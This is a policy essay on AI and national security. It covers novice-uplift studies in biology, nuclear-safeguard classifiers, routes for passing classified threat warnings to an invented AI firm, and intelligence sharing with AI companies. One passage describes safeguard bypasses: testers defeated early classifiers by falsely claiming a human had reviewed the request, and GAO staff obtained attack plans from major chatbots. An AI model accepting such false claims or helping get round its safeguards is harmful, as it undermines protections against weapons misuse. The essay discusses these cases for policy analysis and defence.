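US law has no equivalent of Restricted Data for chemistry or biology. Scientists publish most of the relevant knowledge, and a virologist without a clearance can write a hard question and mark the answer. Private groups and companies can therefore do much more of this testing themselves. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

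Governments still bring experienced specialists, access to unreleased models and insight into several companies. The American and British institutes included biology in their joint test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. CAISI's detailed public results since then mostly concern hacking and general ability, so outsiders know more about UK AISI's work on biology and chemistry. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models first matched PhD-level scientists on its open-ended questions in these fields in 2024 and now perform well above them.

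The national laboratories can test how much AI models help people with hands-on laboratory work. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a plan to measure how well GPT-4o could help experts and novices with laboratory tasks, including by watching them work and talking to them. A written exam does not measure that kind of help, which may matter more to a novice than additional written instructions.

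### How much models help novices

A model that passes an exam may still be poor at helping a beginner. Researchers measure how much a model helps beginners with uplift studies. They give one group of beginners access to the internet and a second group access to both the internet and an AI model, then compare the results.

Anthropic ran a small study of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25% of the marks, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each group had only about ten people, so the ratio is rough. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger weapons safeguards, and released the model with them. UK AISI's trends report gives a larger effect for a narrower task. Novices with a model were almost five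 times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) was broader, with eight sets of problems that participants solved at a computer. Some sets allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

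A hands-on trial produced a much less dramatic result. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI models, on tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from genetic material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the group with AI (four of 77) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet (five of 76).

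So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. Their interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

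The written studies and the laboratory trial are compatible. A model can greatly improve a beginner's plan and still do little to prevent clumsy handling, contaminated samples or failed steps that the beginner doesn't notice. The written studies therefore probably overstate how much a model helps a beginner make a weapon. But the trial used models that are now more than a year old, and a person with some laboratory training might gain more from the same advice. A government that wants to know about current models would have to repeat the trial, which takes months, far longer than any test before release.

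Researchers could hardly run an open trial of this kind for nuclear weapons, because a successful participant might produce Restricted Data. So officials have to rely on experts to judge the model's answers.

### Is a nuclear filter worth having?

Sceptics can argue that the nuclear filter protects against an unlikely danger. Building a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot can't supply. The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this argument, holding that physical barriers and mature security "substantially mitigate" the risks AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, which is less true in biology or hacking.

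The Frontier Model Forum still considers the work essential. Its researchers see AI mainly as something that could speed up existing threats to nuclear infrastructure, for example by making a serious attack easier to plan. The concern is reasonable, but a filter built to detect questions about weapon design may miss one about a power station's guards. The filter makes more sense as protection against a state that already has nuclear material and wants technical help. It is also fairly cheap to run on a sample of traffic, so it doesn't have to stop many people to be worthwhile.

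The more serious worry is that safeguards may give false comfort. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had got round the safeguards on four major AI platforms. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says the staff obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026) identifies the platforms as Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Neither plan tested the nuclear classifier, but both came from the platforms of companies that had invested heavily in safeguards.

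Classifiers can fail in simple ways. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, published by Anthropic, reports that government testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic fixed the flaw, and the example is a good argument for outside testing. Defences have become harder to beat. UK AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. That much expert work would deter many amateurs, but not a foreign intelligence service.

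A classifier may also reveal some of the information it protects. A spy could send hundreds of similar questions, note which ones the company blocks, and learn what worries the NNSA. A classifier that silently alerts reviewers, as Anthropic's did at first, reveals much less than one that blocks the answer. Neither kind helps with an open-weight model, because users can run the model without the classifier.

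Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, governments may do better to control what happens after someone has the information. For nuclear weapons, that means guarding nuclear material, which governments already do. For biological weapons, it means measures such as having companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their customers and orders. These controls work whichever model a person uses, including a stolen or downloaded one, but they don't warn officials that someone has started asking. A filter can give that warning if it raises few enough false alarms for somebody to read its alerts.

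## Passing classified threat information to a company

When an intelligence agency discovers a plot against an AI company, the people who could act on the information usually lack the clearance to read it. The NNSA had the same problem with its nuclear test results. The agency can publish a warning with the secrets left out, tell a few people in confidence, or send the full report to a company authorized to hold it. In general, the more a warning contains, the fewer people are allowed to see it and the less they are allowed to do about it.

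### From an intercept to a warning

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the NSA intercepts a message from a foreign intelligence officer to his superiors. It concerns Tom Adler, an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company that is about to release the model Heron. The officer has posed as a scout for an investment fund, bought Adler two dinners and asked how Larkfield backs up its models. He plans to meet Adler again in Vienna on 20 March.

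Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that receives a classified report from the NSA may normally pass it to readers who meet the conditions for access, including some at companies that run critical infrastructure. But if the NSA marks the report "originator controlled", nobody may pass it on without the NSA's consent. If the report draws on a message that an allied service intercepted, American officials would normally need the ally's consent too.

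The NSA has to weigh the benefit of the warning against the risk to the source. The message may be one of hundreds that the NSA reads on the same channel, and the foreign service will abandon the channel if it learns of the interception. So the NSA may withhold the wording of the message but release the fact that an approach is under way.

Sharing Adler's name requires a separate decision. If he is American, the NSA's privacy rules normally require it to replace his name with a phrase such as "a US person", and an official who wants the name must explain why. The FBI, which leads the work against foreign spies inside the United States, would probably make that request and take the warning to Larkfield.

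### Five routes to the company

A public advisory is a warning that anyone can read. Several agencies often sign it together, so they all have to agree on the text.

A tear line is the part of an intelligence report written for readers with a lower clearance or none, and it leaves out whatever would expose the source. An analyst who writes one with the report saves the days or weeks that a later request for a releasable version can take.

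In a one-time briefing, one or two executives sign a nondisclosure agreement, and an official then tells them a particular secret but gives them no further access. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head waive the usual eligibility rules in an emergency, but only to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Two dinners with an engineer might not meet that standard, and officials would then have to vet the executives before briefing them.

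Employees with personal clearances can read a classified threat report in a government building, such as in a secure room at an FBI office, even if their company has no facility clearance. A company with a facility clearance can build a team of cleared staff, and if it is also approved to store classified material, the team can keep the report on the company's premises.

| Route | Likely speed | Detail | What the company may do |
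|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Weeks or months | Methods and typical targets | Tell anyone |
| Tear line | Hours or days | The main fact, without the source | Tell the staff its markings allow, and act |
| One-time briefing | Days | Possibly a name | Act in ways agreed with the agency |
| Cleared staff in a government room | A day or two, if they already have clearances | The report and answers to questions | Discuss it with other cleared people who need to know |
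| Facility clearance | Hours, once everything is in place | The report, updates and technical data | Work on it in an approved room |

These speeds are rough estimates, and the last two depend on preparation. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects that clearing company staff will remain slow and that few people will be cleared. A company that starts the paperwork after the NSA intercepts the message will not finish before the meeting in Vienna.

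### What Larkfield can do about Adler

The agencies could publish an advisory warning that foreign officers are posing as investors to meet AI engineers. Larkfield could show it to its whole staff, and Adler might recognise his dinner companion and report him. But the advisory would probably come out after 20 March. The foreign service would also read it and change its cover story.

A tear line might read: "A foreign service is cultivating a Larkfield employee with access to model backups. Its officer is posing as an investor." Suppose 40 employees have such access. Larkfield can require a second person to approve any copying of Heron's weights, limit how much data may leave the backup servers, and remind all 40 to report contacts with investors. These steps protect the model without anyone at Larkfield knowing which employee the officer has met.

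If the FBI gives Larkfield's head of security a one-time briefing, she can learn Adler's name and look at what he has copied. But she can't tell her log analysts why she wants his records. If she cuts off only Adler's access, he may ask why and mention it to his new friend. She and the FBI might agree to impose a new rule on all 40 employees so Adler doesn't stand out.

Cleared staff who read the report in a government room can question the analyst who wrote it. They might learn that the officer asked about one storage site in Ohio. If the engineer who runs that site has no clearance, the staff can tell her to strengthen its defences but can't explain why. With Heron's launch a few weeks away, she may sensibly put the job off.

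With a facility clearance, Larkfield's team could work on the case for weeks. The NSA might give the team the addresses of servers that the foreign service uses, and the team could bring copies of Larkfield's connection logs into the secure room and search them for those addresses. Taking the results out is harder, because a match would reveal an address that the NSA wants to keep secret.

Larkfield would probably do best with both a tear line on the first day, so that it can protect the backups, and a briefing for the head of security soon afterwards.

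Adler may have done nothing wrong, since intelligence officers often befriend people long before asking them for secrets. The FBI could warn him, but if he has already agreed to help, the warning would end any chance of watching him secretly. Larkfield would also take a risk by dismissing him, because it could not show a court the evidence.

Twitter faced a similar decision in 2015. Western officials warned the company that Saudi agents had persuaded one of its engineers, Ali Alzabarah, to spy on users, according to Engadget's *Saudi Arabia groomed Twitter employee for spying* (2018). The NZ Herald reported that Alzabarah had access to users' phone numbers and internet addresses. On 2 December, Twitter confronted him, took his laptop and escorted him from the building. SecureWorld, citing court documents, reported that he called the Saudi consul general and flew to Saudi Arabia with his family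 the next morning.

The Justice Department later charged him as an illegal Saudi agent, but by then he was out of reach. The warning still led Twitter to end his access and alert dozens of people whose accounts he had checked. A company that wants to protect its users or its models has reason to act at once, while investigators may want it to wait.

### Facility clearance in practice

Companies hold classified American information under the National Industrial Security Program, which President George H. W. Bush established in 1993. Officials designed it mainly for contractors that need classified information to do government work. An agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company and show that it needs access. The company must be organised under American law, get security clearances for its most senior managers, appoint a security officer and run a programme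 to detect disloyal insiders.

An AI company with a classified defence contract can easily find a sponsor. A developer without such a contract may need warnings just as badly, but the system is organised around contracts, and a general interest in information about spying does not fit it.

Contracts can also end for reasons unrelated to spying. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. So a company that disagrees with the government over how its models are used, as Anthropic did, might need an exception to keep a contract through which it receives warnings.

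Before granting a clearance, officials check for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company must disclose foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, along with foreign directors, debts and income. A company with a foreign stake can still be cleared, and the remedy depends on how much power the stake gives its owner.

Suppose a foreign government's fund owns 8% of Larkfield. If the fund cannot appoint a director, a resolution by Larkfield's board to keep the fund away from classified information may be enough. If it can appoint one but does not control the company, Larkfield would probably need a security control agreement, under which cleared American outside directors help oversee the protection of that information. If the fund controlled Larkfield, the government would demand stricter terms or refuse. Frontier developers raise large sums, some from foreign state funds, and each new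 investment can reopen the question of which terms apply.

President Obama tried to help companies without classified contracts in Executive Order 13691 of February 2015. The order encouraged companies to form groups to share information about cyber threats. It also added the Department of Homeland Security to the agencies that can approve sharing classified information under the industrial security program, so that the department could reach operators of critical infrastructure.

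The order only partly fits AI companies. AI isn't one of the government's 16 recognised critical infrastructure sectors, so a developer would have to qualify as part of another, most likely information technology. The order is also limited to cybersecurity. It could help the government tell Larkfield about malicious software, but it doesn't cover ordinary counterintelligence, such as a report about dinners with an engineer.

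### A sharing law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the act's main protections limit companies' legal liability, disclosure under public-records law, antitrust claims and regulators' use of what companies share.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* reports one extension to 30 September 2026, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports another to 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber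 information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. Matishak (2026) noted in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Act would lapse that Friday unless Congress acted, and that it had already lapsed several times in two years. The Trump administration wants a multi-year renewal. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate in 2027.

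If the Act lapsed, the FBI could still warn Larkfield about Adler. But the company's lawyers would have less to rely on if Larkfield wanted to ask other developers whether a supposed investor had approached their engineers too. Even while in force, the Act is poorly suited to that exchange, because it protects the sharing of technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server, and a supposed investor's name is not clearly one of them.

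### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in September 2023 and placed it inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already worked with private industry, SecurityWeek reported. By September 2024 the parent centre had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies, its head told The Washington Times (2024).

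President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made foreign operations against American AI companies a leading intelligence priority and directed agencies to give developers timely information about spies and cyberattacks. Its replacement, NSPM-11, kept the aim of sharing. It gave three senior officials and the NSA, working through the AI Security Center, 120 days (until 3 October) to develop partnerships with companies. These may include joint red-teaming, better protection for data centres and technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

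The support for contractors could matter most to a small developer, which may not have a security team that can use an intelligence report. But Horizon reports that the AI Security Center also helps CAISI with evaluations and supplies experts to a project on running commercial models on the most highly classified systems. A specialist who understands both model weights and foreign intelligence services would be useful in all three jobs.

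The public mostly sees general advice, such as the NSA's May 2025 guidance on protecting AI training data. On 8 December 2026 the agency said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI laboratories' "models, research, and people", and that it was working with the laboratories on a common defence (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

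The statement is good evidence that the NSA considers the threat current, but it did not describe any specific warning or what a company did with one. It also appeared to be a response to reports that the NSA was considering restrictions on cryptography research, as The Straits Times noted in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026). A company may find it harder to confide in an agency that warns it about spies if the same agency also presses it about its research.

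President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a different channel, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Companies in many industries use such centres to exchange warnings and deal with the government. The AI centre would be the first for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. In early 2026 an official at CISA told Cybersecurity Dive that a draft memo was circulating among agencies but that there was no timeline.

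The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) pointed out that the plan relies on sharing mechanisms built on the 2015 Act, so the new centre's legal basis would be uncertain from the start. CISA's position is also weak. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" when the White House set up its AI task force in October 2026.

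### The September 2026 distillation advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the agencies allege that the six have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six in February.

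The advisory is fairly specific for a public document. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory accuses Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. It also describes how the companies spread their requests over many accounts and platforms, hid behind proxies, and bought access through cloud providers and resellers. The agencies believe that leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but do not direct it.

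These details are useful because no developer can see the others' logs. If a Chinese company splits 20,000 requests a day equally among Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each American company sees only 5,000, perhaps spread over hundreds of accounts. Someone who can combine the four sets of records is much more likely to recognise a single campaign. Publishing the details also warns cloud providers and resellers, which carry some of the traffic and would be hard to reach through classified briefings.

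The agencies went further and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The number of tokens alone can't support that claim, since ten billion tokens would be only about 0.03% of a training text of 30 trillion. But developers can use a small amount of high-quality text late in training to teach a model to reason or write code, so the share of tokens may greatly understate the benefit. Settling the question would require comparing models trained with and without the copied material.

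Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had promised to share intelligence on these campaigns, including the tactics involved, with American AI companies. The advisory came out four and a half months after that promise. The companies may have received private warnings in the meantime, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly the government told them, but it does suggest how long everyone else may wait.

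Some of the wider audience could do little with the advisory. WaterISAC, the information-sharing centre for water utilities, passed it to members "for situational awareness" and suggested that they ask AI suppliers how they detect account abuse, a reasonable but not very urgent question for a water company.

### Hersman's case for a fusion centre

Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, considers these arrangements too improvised. In July 2026 she proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and AI company staff with security clearances would jointly study classified intelligence and the companies' findings. The center would have its own classified computers and focus first on biological weapons.

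Hersman argues that a company may see a user asking worrying questions about a virus without knowing whether any hostile state has a programme that needs the answers, while an intelligence agency may know about the programme but not the user. She says existing bodies can exchange unclassified warnings but don't have the legal authority, the secure computers or enough people with high clearances to combine what the two sides know. Companies also have a legal reason to stay silent, because export control laws can make it an offence to pass on findings that would help someone build a weapon.

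Hersman's example of what goes wrong is the dispute over the June 2026 export controls, which kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline until 30 June. She calls it a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went.

A fusion centre might not have helped much in that case. Anthropic called the problem that triggered the controls a narrow jailbreak, while the government thought it serious enough to restrict both models. They could still have disagreed if they had shared the same classified information, because the dispute was partly about how much risk to accept.

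The centre would also be of limited use against spies. Hersman sensibly wants to keep it separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, because companies would share less with a body that might prosecute them or use their data for espionage. But the warning about Adler starts with foreign intelligence collection and soon becomes an FBI matter. The centre could tell Larkfield how foreign intelligence services usually approach engineers, though the FBI would still have to handle Adler's case.

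Hersman's proposed firewall, which would bar the government from using shared information to punish companies, creates a further problem. If a company told the centre that its model could help design a dangerous pathogen, officials would be under great pressure to restrict the model, and a promise in a memorandum would probably not stop them. Congress could write the firewall into law, but the government might then know of a serious danger and be unable to act on its best evidence. The law could make an exception for such cases, but companies would worry about the exception.

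The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape* instead recommends building on existing sharing mechanisms. RAND, a research organisation, describes one arrangement in which companies regulate their own security and the government gives them more intelligence and technical help. Neither approach needs a new institution, but they don't by themselves provide a room where a virologist from an AI company can discuss a secret report.

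The lack of that room is the best argument for Hersman's proposal. Axios reported that Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about threats. Officials can't clear staff, install classified computers and sign antitrust agreements in the middle of a crisis. A small centre for biological, chemical and nuclear threats would therefore make sense, but the case for running all AI threat intelligence through it is much weaker. Hersman herself recommends filling gaps before centralising anything.

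### How warnings go wrong

Many warnings are too vague to use. "Foreign services are targeting AI companies" is true, but Larkfield's head of security presumably knew it already. Suppose that 40 of the company's 2,000 employees have access to model backups. A warning that mentions this access would let her focus on those 40 people and identify which servers to protect, even though it names nobody. An agency can test a draft by asking what the recipient would do differently after reading it, and rewrite it if the answer is nothing.

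People who hear a detailed warning may not pass it on. An executive who learns a secret in a briefing can face prosecution for repeating it, so she may say too little even when she could safely say more. She can reduce this problem by asking, before she leaves, for one sentence that she may share with her engineers. Hersman also recommends lowering the classification of shared intelligence on a fixed timetable. This would help with slow threats, such as a campaign to copy a model, but not with a meeting 19 days away.

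The company can also expose the source by acting on the warning. If only three people in the foreign service knew about the Vienna meeting and Larkfield suddenly cancels Adler's trip, the service will investigate those three. One of them may be an American informant, who could go to prison or be killed. Larkfield might need an innocent explanation, such as a ban on all staff travel before Heron's launch. The originating agency has to trust people it barely knows to keep up that story, which helps explain why it may refuse consent.

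Finally, a warning can lead a company to suspect innocent employees. Suppose the tear line names the foreign country, and five of the 40 employees with access were born there. Even if the service had recruited one of them, the other four would be innocent. In fact all five are innocent, because Adler was born in Oregon. Managers who quietly moved them off the project would lose good engineers, discourage other employees from reporting suspicious approaches, and probably break the law against national-origin discrimination.

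The US government has made this mistake on a larger scale. The Justice Department began its China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had objected that it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent. The clearance system makes the problem worse because it generally admits only American citizens, so a foreign engineer who knows Heron's storage system better than anyone may be the last to hear that it is in danger. Requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights avoids much of this problem because the rule applies to all 40 employees and would stop Adler as well.

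## Sharing intelligence about foreign competitors

The warning about Tom Adler would help Larkfield stop a foreign service from stealing its model. An intelligence agency may also learn things that would help Larkfield build a better model or beat a foreign rival to market. American policy has long kept agencies from gathering foreign companies' secrets for that purpose. But in December 2026, The Washington Post reported that the CIA was briefing leading AI companies on China's AI work to help them stay ahead.

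### Defending a company or helping it compete

Suppose the CIA has a source inside Lanhai, an invented Chinese developer that competes with Larkfield, and the source reports four things.

| What the source reports | Use for defence | Use for competition |
|---|---|---|
| Lanhai has bought passwords to Larkfield's servers | Larkfield can change them | Almost none |
| Lanhai has found a way past Heron's filters | Larkfield can repair the filters | Slight, since customers prefer a secure product |
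| Lanhai will release a model that hacks as well as Heron in June | Larkfield can help its customers fix their software first | Larkfield can cut its prices before June |
| Lanhai has halved the cost of training a model | Almost none | Larkfield can copy the method |

The passwords are plainly a matter of defence and the training method is plainly commercial, but the June release is both.

Even a very short tip can be commercially valuable. Suppose Larkfield has eight ideas for cutting its training costs, each takes three weeks to test, and only one works. Testing them in random order would take 13.5 weeks on average (4.5 tests). If the CIA tells Larkfield which idea worked at Lanhai, the company needs only one test and saves an average of 10.5 weeks. Officials therefore can't make a briefing commercially harmless just by withholding documents and code.

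Governments also study foreign industry for their own use. *A Consumer's Guide to Intelligence*, a 1995 CIA handbook quoted in *Economic Intelligence in the Post-Cold War Era*, defined economic intelligence as covering foreign economic resources, activities and policies. A Treasury official might use a report on Lanhai to design sanctions. The dispute is over whether governments should give such a report to Lanhai's competitors.

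### The rule against commercial espionage

President Obama put the rule in writing in Presidential Policy Directive 28 of January 2014. It allowed agencies to collect foreign trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. Under a footnote, looking for sanctions violations, for example, did not count as seeking such an advantage.

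President Biden revoked most of the directive in October 2022, including this ban, but restated the ban in nearly the same words in Executive Order 14086. The Trump administration had still not lifted it by late October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a South China Morning Post article. A president could repeal the order at any time, but the European Union relies on it to let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, so amending the one clause would cause less trouble than repealing the whole order.

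The written rule is narrower than its reputation suggests. Executive Order 14086 governs signals intelligence, which mostly means intercepted communications. The CIA is best known for recruiting human sources, and a report from one, such as an engineer at Lanhai, would probably fall outside the order. The clause also restricts only the purpose of collection. If the NSA reads Lanhai's messages to find out whether the company works for the Chinese army, and happens to learn the training method, it has not broken the clause. Whether anyone may then tell Larkfield depends on other rules and on custom.

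In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), David Cohen, the CIA's deputy director under Obama and Biden, traces the history of the long-standing US custom of not giving intelligence to private companies. In the early 1970s, the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit carmakers, but the president's advisory board rejected the plan as "inappropriate". A nonpartisan commission endorsed the ban again in 1996. Many intelligence officers agreed with it, including one who told Robert Gates, then the CIA's director, of being willing to die for the country "but not for a company".

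In September 2015 Obama and President Xi Jinping also agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' competitive benefit, or knowingly support such theft. No court can enforce this political commitment, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Neither government appears to have formally withdrawn. Because the commitment covers only hacking, the CIA could pay a Lanhai engineer for the training method without breaching it.

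Larkfield would have its own legal worries. The US law against stealing trade secrets exempts "otherwise lawful activity" by American government bodies. The exemption may not protect a company that knowingly uses a secret the government stole, and a foreign court would have no reason to apply it. Larkfield's lawyers might sensibly ask the CIA not to describe the method.

### The CIA's briefings

The Post reported on 8 December 2026 that the CIA was sharing "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" with leading American AI companies, as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The CIA had created a new internal unit to handle the sharing, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). The companies reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but the Post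 could not independently establish which companies took part or how much the CIA told them. The CIA declined to comment, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond.

The Post wrote that the briefings "appear to break with" the policy against giving companies foreign trade secrets. The word "appear" is reasonable, because whether the briefings break with the policy depends on what they contain. An estimate of how many advanced chips Chinese developers will have next year could help an American company plan without revealing any one firm's secrets, but a description of how DeepSeek trains its models would probably reveal DeepSeek's.

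US officials told the Post that they were responding to China's use of spies to get American technology for Chinese companies. This is an argument for reciprocity more than for defence, since telling OpenAI about a Chinese rival's progress does nothing to stop the rival from stealing. Threat Beat's *Closing the Frontier AI Gap* quotes the White House memorandum NSPM-11 as directing agencies to form partnerships that "help secure" America's most advanced AI. That wording fits a warning about theft better than an analysis of a competitor.

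The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had already said publicly on 8 September that information held by Chinese firms in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology could count as intelligence for the agency. *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary from China Military, noted that The New York Times called such openness "rare". Ellis was talking about what intelligence the CIA collects, whereas the briefings add companies to those who receive it.

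Congress is the main outside check on this sharing. The National Security Act requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees informed of significant intelligence activities, which would seem to include running a unit that gives secrets to private companies. The committees can ask to see what the CIA has shared, but competitors and the public cannot.

### Cohen's case for dropping the ban

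Cohen argues that the reasons for the ban no longer apply. During much of the Cold War, governments sponsored most of the research important to national security, so the CIA could help the country by giving foreign secrets to the Air Force or a weapons laboratory. Private companies now make many of the important advances in AI, chips and quantum science. The United States also once had such a large technological lead that it would have lost more than it gained by making commercial spying acceptable. Cohen thinks that China has since narrowed or erased that lead in many technologies, and that by abstaining the United States has "tilted the playing field against itself".

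Cohen would formally lift the ban, but the United States would spy in this way only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would share the results only with designated frontier industries, 凤凰网 reported. He also wants rules and oversight to preserve competition and keep officials from using the intelligence for partisan or personal ends. The lawyer Stewart Baker had also called for rethinking the "taboo" a year and a half earlier, in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (2025).

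Cohen's point about where research now happens is persuasive. If the most important AI laboratories are private, intelligence that only officials can read may never reach anyone able to use it. His claim that the United States loses out by abstaining from commercial espionage is weaker for AI. He cites 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology, but extensive Chinese theft doesn't show that American developers would gain much by stealing back. British and American tests in 2026 put China's best open-weight models several months behind the American frontier, and anyone can already download and study those models.

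American companies could still learn something from intelligence about Chinese developers, who have had to work with fewer advanced chips and so may know more about training cheaply. Their unreleased models may also be better than their public ones. But the CIA has a limited number of specialists who understand both China and AI, and studying Lanhai's training costs would leave them less time to look for people like Adler. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that agencies needed to put more resources into protecting AI companies from spies.

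### Favouritism and exposed sources

Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund, sees corruption as the most obvious danger in Cohen's proposal. A government could reward its friends with valuable secrets, and Chase expects the choice of recipients to become messy. The five companies named in the Post's report are large and well connected, and a start-up with no cleared staff could fall further behind them without knowing why.

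The government could also withhold briefings to pressure a company. Anthropic has already lost business with the Defense Department over how the military may use its models. If OpenAI and Google received a valuable briefing that Anthropic did not, Anthropic would have another reason to give way in the next dispute. Officials could reduce this danger by publishing the conditions for taking part and giving every qualified company the same briefing on the same day. If the aim is to keep America ahead of China, officials have little reason to favor one American company over another.

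However, equal treatment would make sources harder to protect, because more people would know the secret. Commercial intelligence is also unusually easy to expose, because a company profits from it by using it in products that foreigners can examine. Suppose ten people at Lanhai know the new training method. If Larkfield suddenly halves its prices and describes a similar method to investors, Lanhai's security officers have ten people to question. Larkfield could change its passwords with much less risk to the source, because companies do that all the time.

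Beijing is already making such work harder. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026) reported that, after Ellis's remarks, China's commerce ministry threatened to punish offenders under the country's Counter-Espionage Law. In late October the ministry published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreigners.

### Standing to complain about theft

For years American officials distinguished between spying for the state, which all large countries do, and spying for companies, which the officials condemned. The September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation came out the same day Ellis described Chinese companies as intelligence targets. Three days later China's commerce ministry quoted Directive 28 and Executive Order 14086 against the United States and accused it of double standards, according to 凤凰网's *中方正告美方* (2026). Global Times' *China expresses serious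 concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) reported that, after the Post's report, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said American intelligence agencies were blurring the boundary between security and competition.

President Trump had already weakened the American position. Asked in May 2026 about Chinese theft of intellectual property, he told Fox News, "We do things, and they do things". His indifference alarmed Sue Gordon, a former deputy director of national intelligence, according to Raw Story's *'Like we've changed sides'*.

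The loss may matter little in Beijing, since American protests never stopped the theft, but it could matter more elsewhere. The United States needs other governments to close the front companies and resellers that Chinese developers use, and they may be slower to help a country that also steals technology. Chase adds that companies disclose secrets to a government because it promises to protect them, and asks who would apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are a poor example because they are published anyway, but his worry does apply to model testing. A French or Korean developer would have good reason to keep an unreleased model away from American testers if it thought the CIA might pass on what they learned.

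### Racing on secret estimates

A briefing on a rival's progress may also change how carefully a company works. If the CIA tells Larkfield's chief executive that Lanhai is six weeks from overtaking Heron, she may cut a month of safety testing. She may be unable to explain the decision to most of her staff, who lack clearances, and nobody outside the briefing can correct the estimate if it is wrong.

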